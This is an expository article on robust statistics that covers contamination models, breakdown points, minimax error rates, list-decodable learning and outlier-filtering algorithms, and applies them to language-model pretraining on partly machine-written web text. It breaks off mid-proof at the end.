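# Robust estimation theory and training on partly machine-written web text

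## What it means for training data to be contaminated

Robust statistics is the study of how to learn from data when some of it comes from the wrong source. It began in the 1960s with work by John Tukey and Peter Huber. In its basic problem, a statistician wants to know something about one distribution, but an unknown part of the sample came from somewhere else. The statistician then needs to work out how wrong the estimate can be and how much a better method would help.

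Developers of language models face the same problem on a very large scale. Most of their training text comes from the public web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) found signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing on one page in ten, and attackers can also plant documents on the web. P denotes the distribution one wants to learn (the clean distribution), Q the distribution of everything else in the data (the contaminating distribution), and ε the fraction of the data that comes from Q (the contamination share).

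### From web pages to a trained model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large text corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail how such a corpus is built. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered these by length, symbols, spam phrases and language, which left 38.8 billion, and then removed copies, which left 9.7 billion. They used classifiers to sort the pages into 24 topics, and each topic into 20 tiers of quality. They then chose how heavily to sample each tier. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages.

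Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to lower the average next-token loss. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss there is the negative logarithm of that probability. Over T tokens the average is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(token t | the tokens before it).

This formula doesn't depend on who wrote a token or why. Each document's weight is its length times the number of times it appears in the mix. Sampling changes these weights. For instance, one example curve in *Olmo 3* discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. So the ε that matters for training is the contaminated share of tokens after sampling, which can be well above or below the contaminated share of pages on the web. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the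 whole corpus, including the contamination.

### Adding, removing and replacing

The classic model of contamination is Huber's, from 1964. It assumes that each data point comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where Q can be anything at all. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets*, read the formula one observation at a time: each has probability 1 − ε of coming from P and probability ε of coming from Q.

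In a sample of 100 documents with ε = 0.1, on average 90 come from P and 10 from Q. The number from Q varies by chance, and lies between 7 and 13 in about three samples out of four. If 30% of documents from P mention a price and 90% of documents from Q do, the sample will contain on average 27 + 9 = 36 documents that mention a price, compared with about 30 in a clean sample. Since the documents carry no labels, the statistician sees only the total.

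Q was arbitrary, so anywhere from none to all of its documents might have mentioned prices, which gives an expected count between 27 and 37. Huber contamination cannot move the expected count outside this range because it only adds documents, so every kind of document keeps at least 1 − ε of its clean frequency. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives this condition as an equivalent definition of Huber contamination.

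The usual measure for shifts like these is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and for a list of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. In the price example, P gives the two outcomes probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so the distance is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. The mixture gives them 0.36 and 0.64, so its distance from P is 0.06, which is ε times 0.6. Since total variation distance is at most 1, Huber contamination never moves the data distribution further than ε from P.

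*Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) defines total variation contamination as follows: an adversary picks any distribution within total variation distance ε of P, and the learner draws independent samples from it. The share of documents with prices can now fall to 20% or rise to 40%. Huber's model cannot reach 20% at this ε. Total variation contamination is strictly harsher because the adversary can remove clean documents as well as add bad ones.

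Omission is the loss of clean data from the sample. Statisticians call it subtractive contamination, and Vallinayagam and colleagues describe it as selective censoring, in which each clean data point survives with a probability that may depend on its content. Suppose 30 of 100 clean documents mention prices and 10 documents are lost. If all 10 mentioned prices, the share that mentions prices falls from 30% to 22% (20 of 90). If none did, it rises to 33% (30 of 90). The estimate can therefore be off by up to eight points even though no false document has entered the sample.

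Strong contamination is the harshest of the four. In the definition given by Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, an adversary inspects n points drawn from P and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points.

| Model | What the adversary can do | Adversary sees the sample first | Documents with prices (clean value 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
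| Huber | Add | No | 27% to 37% |
| Omission | Remove | No | 22% to 33% |
| Total variation | Add and remove | No | 20% to 40% |
| Strong | Add and remove | Yes | 20% to 40%, starting from a sample with exactly 30 |

Seeing the sample can help an adversary, but the price example does not show this because the last two rows have the same range. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) gives a counting problem that does. Someone draws values uniformly from an unknown subset of m possible values and wants to estimate the subset's size. Roughly √m draws are enough, because a small subset produces repeats sooner than a large one, and this holds even if an adversary has censored the distribution in advance. An adversary who sees the actual draws can delete the repeats, and the task then takes on the order of m draws. For a million possible values,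 that is around a million draws instead of a thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors.

How much the choice of contamination model matters depends on the task. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that Huber, omission and total variation contamination differ little when the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced a sample. Up to a constant factor, testing under total variation contamination at level ε needs no more data than testing under Huber contamination at level 2ε. Blanc and Valiant proved a similar but much more general result about adversaries. Any method that withstands an adversary who commits in advance can also withstand one who sees the sample first, if it is given polynomially more data and run on a random subset of it.

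This theorem is of little practical help when the supply of web text is finite, because the bound on the required sample grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. A method that needs 1,000 documents could need about a trillion, a hundred times what *Olmo 3* had left after removing copies. The bound also depends on the number of possible values a data point can take, and when that number is infinite the equivalence can fail. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) gives a class of distributions that can be learned from clean data but that no amount of data makes learnable against an adversary who sees the sample, whether that adversary adds points or removes them.

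### Which model fits web text

Most machine-written pages fit Huber's model reasonably well, because their publishers do not study the rest of the crawl before they publish. They want advertising revenue, search traffic or less work, and have no interest in what a future model learns from the pages. Huber's model is, if anything, too pessimistic here, since it allows for the worst possible Q and nobody designed the actual Q to do damage.

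An attacker who plants documents can download the same public archive as the developers, study whatever filters they have released, and write the documents afterward. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) lists such data poisoning among the malicious causes of contamination, and a guarantee against it has to hold in the strong model. That model also lets the attacker delete other people's pages, which someone who plants pages usually cannot do. The additive adversary of *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) is a closer match. It sees the clean sample and may then add to it, so ε = 0.1 would mean adding 10 documents to 90 clean ones. However, the fraction of planted documents is an awkward measure of the threat, since their number can matter more.

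Omission gets less attention than either, but it is publicly visible. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined robots.txt files, in which websites list the crawlers they do not want. Among sites that had such a file, 1,908 of 3,179 reputable news sites (60%) disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 45 of 493 misinformation sites (9%). The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. Limiting a corpus to the sites that allow every AI crawler would raise the share of misinformation sites from 13% to 26% through omission alone. The effect on real corpora is smaller, because a site that bars one crawler may admit another and because compliance is voluntary.

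Web pages violate an assumption shared by all of these descriptions. Huber's model and total variation contamination take the documents to be independent draws, and strong contamination starts from independent draws, but many web pages are copies of others. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that removing exact copies reduced 184.9 billion crawled documents to 41.4 billion, and in *Olmo 3* the same step discarded 67% of the pages that had passed the earlier filters.

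Suppose the 100 documents arrive as ten batches of ten identical copies, and each batch comes from Q with probability 0.1. The expected number of bad documents is still ten, but about a third of such samples contain none and about a quarter contain twenty or more. If the documents were independent, only about one sample in 500 would contain twenty or more. Deduplication corrects much of this, but not all. Advertisements, navigation bars and template text survived the filters in the crawl that *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes, and deliberately repeating the best pages up to seven times adds copies back.

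### What counts as clean text

Everything so far takes P as given. For the web, P is hard to name.

The web was not clean even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Free machine translation has been online since 1997, and Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, traced its effects in Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. They matched sentences that were translations of one another, 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, and found that 57% belonged to groups spanning three or more languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations were, which suggests machine translation. In less widely used languages, such text made up a large fraction of all web text, and much of it seems to have started as low-quality English articles written to earn advertising money.

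Even carefully cleaned corpora contained machine-generated text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) audited C4, a widely used training set, and examined patents.google.com, the site that supplied the most tokens. More than a tenth of the site's patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so their English text was a machine translation. Others were paper documents that had been scanned and converted to text by software.

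Developers also include some machine-written text deliberately. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), several recent models used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that, at larger data budgets, a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds natural web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no such speed-up. In *Olmo 3*, sources labelled synthetic supply more than half of the 100 billion tokens in a shorter second stage of training. Its quality classifier, which is the closest the project comes to defining good web text, was trained on four sets of positive examples, three of which consist largely of chatbot output. If P means "written by a person", these developers are deliberately contaminating their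 own data and getting better models as a result.

We need a definition of contamination because the data alone cannot show whether a corpus is contaminated. Suppose 36% of the documents in a corpus mention a price. The corpus might be a mixture of a P in which 30% of documents mention a price and a Q in which a larger share do. It might instead combine a P in which 40% do with a Q that never mentions prices, or it might be clean, with a true share of 36%. A larger sample would estimate the 36% more precisely but would not help us choose among these three explanations.

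Besides a stated target, the theory needs assumptions about what P can look like. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example. Suppose a distribution over numbers has one value x that comes up with probability ε, no other value ever comes up twice, and the mean equals x. With clean data, we can find the mean by waiting for a number to repeat. But an adversary who can alter a fraction ε of the sample can replace the copies of x, which removes all information about the mean. Guarantees in robust statistics therefore assume that P belongs to some well-behaved family, such as distributions with bounded variance. Researchers have not agreed on such a family for human writing.

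For a web corpus, the most practical choice of P is human-written text of the kind the developers set out to collect. Synthetic text that they add themselves can be left out of ε, since they know which documents those are and how many there are. ε then covers the other text outside P that came in with the crawl without anyone choosing it, including the machine-translated patents, even if they are useful.

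## Breakdown points and the error that more data cannot remove

### The breakdown point

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into an estimate. The breakdown point, which Frank Hampel introduced in his 1968 doctoral thesis, measures how much bad data it takes to make that estimate worthless. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a simpler version for finite samples in 1983, which *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) states as follows. An adversary changes k of the n points in a sample to any values. The breakdown point is k/n for the smallest k that lets the adversary move the estimate arbitrarily far.

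Suppose five documents have 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 words. Their mean and median are both 500. If the adversary changes the longest document to a million words, the mean jumps to 200,360 and the median stays at 500. Adding an amount M to one value adds M/n to the mean, and M has no limit, so the mean has a breakdown point of 1/n. Even among the 9.7 billion documents that remained in *Olmo 3* after deduplication, changing one could move the mean by any amount.

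If the adversary changes two of the five documents, the median length still lies between the shortest and longest of the three clean ones. If the adversary changes three, the changed documents are a majority and the adversary controls the median. The median of five points therefore has a breakdown point of 3/5, which approaches 1/2 as the sample grows.

No translation-equivariant estimator of a distribution's center can have a breakdown point above 1/2. Translation-equivariant means that adding the same constant to every data point adds that constant to the estimate. To prove the bound, we take any sample with an even number of points and any distance λ, and corrupt half of the sample in two ways. Sample A adds λ to every point in the second half, and sample B subtracts λ from every point in the first half. B is A with every point moved down by λ, so the estimate from B must be exactly λ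 lower than the estimate from A. At least one of these two estimates must therefore be λ/2 or more away from the original estimate. Since λ can be as large as we like, changing half the points can move the estimate arbitrarily far. According to *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), statisticians have known this bound since Donoho's work of 1982.

The proof fails for estimators that are not equivariant, and some of them have a breakdown point of 1. The useless rule "always answer 500 words" is one example. But Davies and Gather point out that using prior knowledge of the possible range can also give a breakdown point of 1, and can be quite reasonable. If we know that documents have between 1 and 100,000 words, we can limit every estimate to that range, and no adversary can push it to infinity. The estimate can still be wrong by almost 100,000 words, so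 a high breakdown point is weak reassurance when the quantity is bounded.

### The error floor

The breakdown point is the fraction of contaminated data at which an estimator's error can become arbitrarily large. Below it, contamination still causes some error that remains however much data we collect. The size of this error floor depends on how far apart two clean distributions can be while contamination still makes them impossible to tell apart.

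Call them P₁ and P₂, and suppose an adversary can choose contaminating distributions Q₁ and Q₂ such that

(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂.

Samples from the two sides then look exactly alike, and no method can say which clean distribution is the true one. Rearranging gives ε(Q₁ − Q₂) = (1 − ε)(P₂ − P₁). Since two distributions are never more than 1 apart in total variation, the left side can cover a difference of at most ε. The right side needs to cover (1 − ε) times the distance between P₁ and P₂. So the trick requires

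TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

The adversary can succeed whenever this condition holds. Q₁ adds the outcomes more common under P₂, Q₂ adds those more common under P₁, and any remaining contamination is the same in both.

With ε = 0.1, the limit ε/(1 − ε) is 0.111. Suppose 37% of the documents in an unlimited sample mention a price. The share among clean documents could be 30%, if every contaminating document mentions a price, or 41.1%, if none does. Any single estimate is wrong by at least 5.6 percentage points in one of these cases. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) proved a general version in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*. For any family of distributions and any measure of error, they consider the two members that differ most by that measure while lying within ε/(1 − ε) of each other. An error on the order of that difference is unavoidable.

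Contaminated data can also pass for clean data, as in the earlier price example. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) gives a general condition for this. Contamination can turn one member of a family exactly into another whenever the second gives every outcome at least 1 − ε times the probability that the first does. A statistician testing the data against the assumed family would then find a perfect fit.

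For numbers drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, we can calculate the floor exactly. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below x. Two such Gaussians with means Δ apart have a total variation distance of 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

Δ/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

No estimate can be closer than Δ/2 to both means, so every estimator has a worst-case error of at least Δ/2. The median achieves this bound. Its error is largest when all the contamination lies on one side, say far to the right. Half of the data then falls below the median, and all of that half is clean, so the median is the point x where (1 − ε)Φ(x) = 1/2. Solving for x gives the same formula, which *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) lists as the maximum bias of the median. This bias is about 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 0.10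 and 0.74 at ε = 0.35.

In this worst case at ε = 0.10, the median of 100 observations has a sampling error of about 0.14, as large as the bias. With a million observations the sampling error is 0.0014, but the bias is still 0.14.

Huber proved in 1964 that no translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. Martin and Zamar (1993) recall this result in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, but add that the median's efficiency is only 2/π on clean Gaussian data. The median therefore needs about 57% more data than the mean to reach the same precision on such data.

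As ε approaches 1/2, the bias goes to infinity, but very slowly. It is 2.06 standard deviations at ε = 0.49 and 2.88 at ε = 0.499. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) finds that the squared error grows only as the logarithm of 1/(1 − 2ε). A Gaussian has so little probability in its tails that the adversary needs almost half of the data to move the median far into them.

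How much the median helps depends on how far the contamination lies from the clean data. If a tenth of the data comes from a Gaussian centered 20 standard deviations away, the mean is off by 2 standard deviations and the median by 0.14. If that Gaussian is centered half a standard deviation away, the errors are 0.050 and 0.049. Robust estimators protect mainly against contamination that looks different from the clean data.

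### The minimax rate in many dimensions

A document has many features, so the relevant problem is to estimate a mean with many coordinates. The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee, ignoring constant factors. For a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, and n data points, it is

√(d/n) + ε.

The first term is sampling noise. Each of the d coordinates has a squared error of about 1/n, so the total squared error is about d/n, and its square root is the estimate's distance from the true mean. Kamath calls the second term the cost of contamination. It contains no d because the total variation distance between two such Gaussians depends only on how far apart their means are, so extra dimensions give the adversary more directions in which to shift the mean without letting it hide a larger shift.

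The two terms are equal when n = d/ε². At ε = 0.1 this takes 100 data points per dimension, and beyond that contamination is the larger source of error. An optimal estimator can therefore tolerate roughly √(nd) bad points before they affect the rate. In 100 dimensions that is 10,000 bad points in a million, or 1%, and a million in ten billion, or 0.01%. Because the tolerable share falls as the dataset grows, a level of contamination that hardly matters in a small dataset can determine the accuracy of a large one.

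Chen and colleagues proved that no estimator beats this rate and that Tukey's median attains it. Tukey's median generalizes the ordinary median to many dimensions. Every plane through a point splits the data in two. The point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any such plane, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. Taking the ordinary median of each coordinate separately is much simpler but much less accurate. An adversary can then bias every coordinate at once, so the error from contamination becomes ε√d, which is 100ε in 10,000 dimensions.

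"An error of order ε" is a fair description only for small contamination shares, because the error grows faster than ε as the share nears the breakdown point. Adrover and Ruiz tabulate the maximum bias of Tukey's median in two or more dimensions as 0.28 at ε = 0.10, 1.47 at ε = 0.30 and 2.43 at ε = 0.33. The bias becomes infinite at the breakdown point of 1/3.

Tukey's median is also infeasible to compute exactly in high dimensions. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, report that other estimators, computable in polynomial time, reach the rate √(d/n) + ε without ε as an input. The filtering algorithms in the next section belong to the same line of work.

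### What breakdown means for a probability model

A language model defines a probability distribution, and the total variation distance between two distributions is at most 1. The model's error in this distance cannot go to infinity, so the definition of breakdown used so far does not apply. Correlations raise the same difficulty because they lie between −1 and 1. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) takes their breakdown point to be the smallest share of contamination that can make two perfectly correlated variables appear negatively correlated. For any measure of error, Chen and colleagues define the breakdown point as the smallest share of contamination ε that can move the estimate by more than a fixed tolerance δ.

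With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the trained model matches the mixture M = (1 − ε)P + εQ, which is at most ε from P. Contamination must therefore make up at least a share δ of the data to move the model by δ. The damage grows in proportion to ε, with no abrupt change at ε = 1/2.

This learner also works by averaging, but it is much sturdier than the mean because the numbers it averages are bounded. The learned frequency of an event is a mean of zeros and ones, one for each of the n documents, so changing a single document can move it by at most 1/n. Document lengths have no such limit, so a single document can raise their mean by any amount.

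There is a similar bound for log loss, the quantity that pretraining minimizes. Since M contains (1 − ε)P, every document x satisfies M(x) ≥ (1 − ε)P(x). Taking negative logarithms gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x) − ln(1 − ε).

Contamination therefore adds at most −ln(1 − ε) to the loss on any clean document, where ε is the contaminated share of documents, not tokens. At ε = 0.35 the bound is 0.43 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), or about 0.0004 nats per token for a 1,000-token document. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, use the same inequality for a half-and-half mixture, where no event is more than twice as likely under the clean distribution as under the mixture.

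| ε | Largest distance (TV) at which clean distributions can be indistinguishable | Worst-case bias of the median, one-dimensional Gaussian | Largest excess log loss per clean document, exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 nats |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 nats |
| 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 nats |
| 0.49 | 0.96 | 2.06 | 0.67 nats |
| 0.50 | 1 | Unlimited | 0.69 nats |
| 0.90 | 1 | Unlimited | 2.30 nats |

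The loss stays so low because the beginning of a document usually indicates which distribution it came from. In the mixture, the prediction for the next token is a weighted average of the predictions under P and under Q, and the weights depend on the text so far. At ε = 0.35, the weight on P starts at 0.65. Once the text so far is ten times as likely under P as under Q, it rises to 0.95, and contamination has little effect on predictions for the rest of the document.

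All of this assumes an exact fit, and a model with limited capacity can do far worse. For example, a learner that can only choose the mean of a single Gaussian with variance 1 minimizes log loss by choosing the sample mean, whose breakdown point is 1/n. If a tenth of the data is centered 20 standard deviations away, the fitted mean is off by 2, which adds 2 nats of loss per clean data point, compared with at most 0.11 for an exact fit. So the same training objective can be very robust or very fragile, depending on whether the model can represent the mixture of P and Q. Real language models lie somewhere in between, and the bound doesn't show where.

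An exact fit would also take more data than exists. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) finds that the minimax error for estimating a distribution over k outcomes from n samples, measured in total variation, is √(k/n) + ε. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, but the final mix of *Olmo 3* held about 6 × 10¹² tokens, far too few to estimate the distribution by counting sequences. A language model has to generalize from patterns that many sequences share, and contamination can alter those patterns in ways that the mixture formula does not describe.

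Low loss on clean text is also a poor guide to what the model generates. Without a prompt, a model that fits the mixture exactly produces a document from Q with probability ε. At ε = 0.35, about a third of its unprompted documents would imitate the contamination, even though its loss on clean documents is barely higher than that of a model fitted to clean text alone.

The bound is least informative about rare contexts. Suppose ε = 0.1, and a phrase opens one clean document in a million and one contaminating document in 10,000. Then 92% of the documents that open with this phrase come from Q, and a user who types it will mostly get continuations from Q. The excess loss on a clean continuation can reach 2.5 nats. The limit of 0.11 nats for the whole document still holds, because the mixture assigns the phrase a much higher probability than P does, which lowers the loss on the phrase by 2.4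 nats. But that reduction does not help a user who supplies the phrase. The problem would hardly affect average loss, since it occurs in only one clean document in a million.

### When most of the data is bad

At ε = 1/2 the limit ε/(1 − ε) reaches 1, so contamination can make any two clean distributions indistinguishable. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied what is still possible when ε is 1/2 or more. They begin with a symmetric case, in which half of the data comes from P and the other half from a copy of P shifted by a large amount. No method can tell which half is real, but a method can find both halves and report two answers, one of which is right.

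This is the idea of list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues had introduced in 2008. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is accurate to within a stated error. The list can be short because bad data that resembles the clean data biases the answer only a little, and the algorithm can separate bad data that differs into its own cluster. When 10% of the data is clean, the dataset can contain at most ten separate clusters as large as the clean one. Bad data without any structure is even less of a problem. Davies and Gather note that it may be possible to find a few points lying close to a straight line even when 99% of the data is noise.

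The main theorems of Charikar and colleagues cover learning problems in which each data point contributes a convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped function of the parameters. Write r for the radius of the set of allowed parameters. Write S for the spread of the clean points' gradients around their average, measured in the direction where they vary most. The clean share is 1 − ε. From the untrusted data alone, their algorithm finds a small ellipse of parameters, and at least one parameter in it has an expected loss on clean data within

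O(Sr/√(1 − ε))

of the best possible. Here O(·) means "up to a constant factor".

If the losses also curve upward at a rate of at least κ in every direction, the algorithm can go further and produce a list. It has at most 2/(1 − ε) entries, and one of them lies within a distance of

O((S/κ) √(log(2/(1 − ε))/(1 − ε)))

of the best parameter. For estimating a mean, S/κ is essentially the standard deviation σ of the clean data in its most variable direction, and the number of data points must be at least d/(1 − ε). With a clean share of 10%, the formula gives about 5.5σ before the constant. That is a poor result in one dimension and a good one in 10,000 dimensions, where a typical clean point can be 100σ from the mean. If at least 51% of the data is clean, one answer is enough.

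The algorithm gives every data point its own copy of the parameters and requires all the copies to lie within one small ellipse. Bad points can then affect the clean ones only by changing the ellipse's shape. The algorithm treats points that change the shape a lot as outliers, removes them, and repeats the procedure.

Someone must still choose an answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues introduced the semi-verified model in the same paper. In this model, the learner has n untrusted points, of which an unknown fraction 1 − ε are clean, and k verified points that certainly come from P. About log m verified points are enough to choose among m candidates. Conversely, if k verified points would solve a problem, the learner can produce a list without them by drawing many groups of k points from the untrusted data and computing an answer from each. If 10% of the points are clean and k = 3,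 one group in a thousand is entirely clean, so a list of a few thousand answers very likely contains a good one.

For some losses, a single verified point is enough. One theorem covers losses that depend on the data only through a weighted sum of its features. In that case, using the untrusted data to narrow down the parameters replaces a factor of √d in the error with 1/√(1 − ε), where d is the number of dimensions and 1 − ε is the clean share of the data. With 10,000 dimensions and a clean share of 10%, the factor falls from 100 to about 3.2. A small amount of trusted data can therefore suffice if untrusted data is plentiful, even when most of the untrusted data is bad.

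However, the final answer can be no more accurate than the best entry on the list. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so semi-verified learners that relied on them had large errors. The best achievable rate for combining a few trusted points with many untrusted ones was still an open question. None of these theorems covers the training of a large neural network, because its loss is not convex.

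Web text has a feature that these models ignore: every page comes with an address and a crawl date. A developer can therefore divide a corpus into sources and judge each one as a whole. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, developed a method for this. The learner has a small reference set from the target distribution and N untrusted sources, source i with mᵢ examples. The discrepancy dᵢ of a source is the largest gap, over all the predictors under consideration, between a predictor's average loss on that source and its average loss on the target. The method then chooses weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimize

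Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

The first term penalizes sources that differ from the target, and the second penalizes reliance on too little data. Their theorem bounds the loss on the target by terms of this form, plus a term for the complexity of the class of predictors. The theorem does not limit how many of the sources may be bad. In their experiments, the method did better than both training on everything and training on the reference set alone, for every type and amount of corruption they tried.

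For example, let λ = 1, and suppose there are a billion web documents and 10,000 reference documents, which also serve as a source with no discrepancy. Using only the reference set gives a penalty of √(1/10,000) = 0.01. Using only the web documents gives a penalty equal to their discrepancy plus 0.00003. So nearly all the weight goes to the web documents if their discrepancy is below 0.01, and none if it is above. But the learner has to estimate that discrepancy from the same 10,000 reference documents, and the estimate can easily be off by 0.01, so a small reference set can be enough to detect a bad source but not to confirm that a source is almost clean.

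### Archives from before 2022 as the trusted sample

Charikar and colleagues require verified points to come from P itself, and Konstantinov and Lampert require the same of their reference set. Web archives from before 2022 are enormous, easy to get, and free of text from ChatGPT and its successors, but being written by people is not enough to make their text trusted in this sense.

Old archives fail to meet this condition in two ways. They contain machine translations and badly scanned patents from the earlier web, and they contain nothing about later events, products or slang. If P is the human-written text of 2026, an archive from 2021 is a sample from a different distribution.

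Let τ be the distance between the archive's distribution and P, and suppose the best candidate on a list is within a distance e of P. By the triangle inequality, that candidate is at most e + τ from the archive's distribution. The candidate closest to the archive's distribution is at least as near to it, so it lies within e + 2τ of P. Choosing the closest candidate is therefore safe when the candidates are very different, such as when one resembles human writing and another resembles advertising spam. But this method cannot guarantee an error much below 2τ, and a larger archive would not help, because τ comes from the passage of time and not from sampling noise.

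An archive has a worse defect when it is used as a reference set for weighting sources, because a discrepancy measures any kind of difference. A site that reports on events since 2022 differs from the archive whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the method would reduce the weight of new human writing as well as machine-written text. The archive is most useful for properties that change slowly, such as grammar.

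In theory, choosing from a short list of m candidates takes only about log m trusted documents, so a small sample may be enough. Developers could draw a few dozen recent pages at random and check with the authors how they wrote them. The pages would need to be a fair sample of P, though, and authors who reply may differ from those who don't.

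## How filtering algorithms remove outliers in many dimensions

Tukey's median reaches the minimax rate, so contamination need not do more damage in 10,000 dimensions than in one. But for decades nobody could compute an estimate this accurate in a reasonable time. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) recall Huber's complaint from 1997 that recent robust methods could not handle a regression problem of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Faster methods existed, but their errors grew with the number of dimensions.

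*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019; first released in 2016) presented the first efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found a method whose error grows only with the square root of the dimension's logarithm. The simplest of the new algorithms is the filter, which repeatedly removes points that inflate the variance in some direction.

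### Why simpler remedies fail

Suppose the clean points come from a Gaussian in d = 10,000 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, and ε = 0.05. The squared distance of a clean point from the mean is a sum of 10,000 squared Gaussian values, so the distance is close to √d = 100. Nearly all clean points lie between 98 and 102 from the mean. An adversary puts all the bad points at one spot, 1 above the true mean in every coordinate. That spot is exactly 100 from the mean.

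The sample mean is now off by 0.05 in each coordinate. Over 10,000 coordinates this adds up to a distance of √(10,000 × 0.05²) = 5.

Discarding points by length stops the adversary from placing bad points arbitrarily far away, which reduces an unlimited error to one of order ε√d. It can't reduce the error further here, because a cutoff above 100 keeps every bad point and a cutoff below 100 discards at least half of the clean ones.

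Taking the median of each coordinate is slightly worse, with an error of 0.066 per coordinate and 6.6 in total. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, does no better. Every data point pulls on it equally hard, however far away it is. The bad points all pull in one direction, and the clean points balance them only once the estimate has moved by about 5.3.

Tukey's median would work, but computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in general. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a variant that checks a finite grid of directions, but the size of the grid is exponential in the dimension d. Even 2^d has more than 3,000 digits.

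There may be no better test of whether a single point is bad. If the adversary had put the bad points at distance 100 in random directions, they would look just like clean points, but they would do almost no harm because their effects on the mean would cancel. To move the mean far, the bad points have to lie in a similar direction, and an algorithm can detect that pattern.

### Why a shifted mean comes with a large variance

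Suppose bad points make up a share ε of the data and move the mean by an amount s in some direction. On average they must then lie s/ε from the true mean in that direction. The average of their squared distances is at least the square of that average, so they add at least

ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε

to the mean squared distance from the true mean in that direction. A shift of 5 at ε = 0.05 adds 500, while the clean points contribute less than 1. The variance around the shifted mean is a little lower, at about 476. We can detect such an excess without trying every direction, because the direction of largest variance is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and computers can find it quickly.

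To turn this into a theorem, we need to know that the clean points do not have strange variances of their own, even after an adversary or the algorithm has removed some of them. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set of clean points (ε, δ)-stable if two conditions hold for every direction v (a vector of length 1) and for every subset containing at least 1 − ε of the points:

- the average of v·(x − μ) over the subset is at most δ in absolute value;
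- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over the subset is within δ²/ε of 1.

Here μ is the true mean, and the 1 is the known variance of the clean distribution. If the clean covariance is known but different, rescaling the data reduces the problem to this case.

For Gaussian data, the tails determine δ. Removing the top 5% of values from a standard Gaussian lowers its mean by 0.109, and removing the 5% furthest from zero lowers its variance from 1 to 0.76. Both changes are compatible with δ = 0.11, so a very large Gaussian sample is (0.05, 0.11)-stable. In general, δ for a Gaussian is of order ε√log(1/ε).

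If the clean set is stable and no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, the sample mean is within O(δ + √(ελ)) of the true mean. The proof splits the data into the surviving clean points, a share 1 − ε, and the bad points, a share ε. Let D be the distance between the means of these two groups. In the direction that joins the two means, the total variance is

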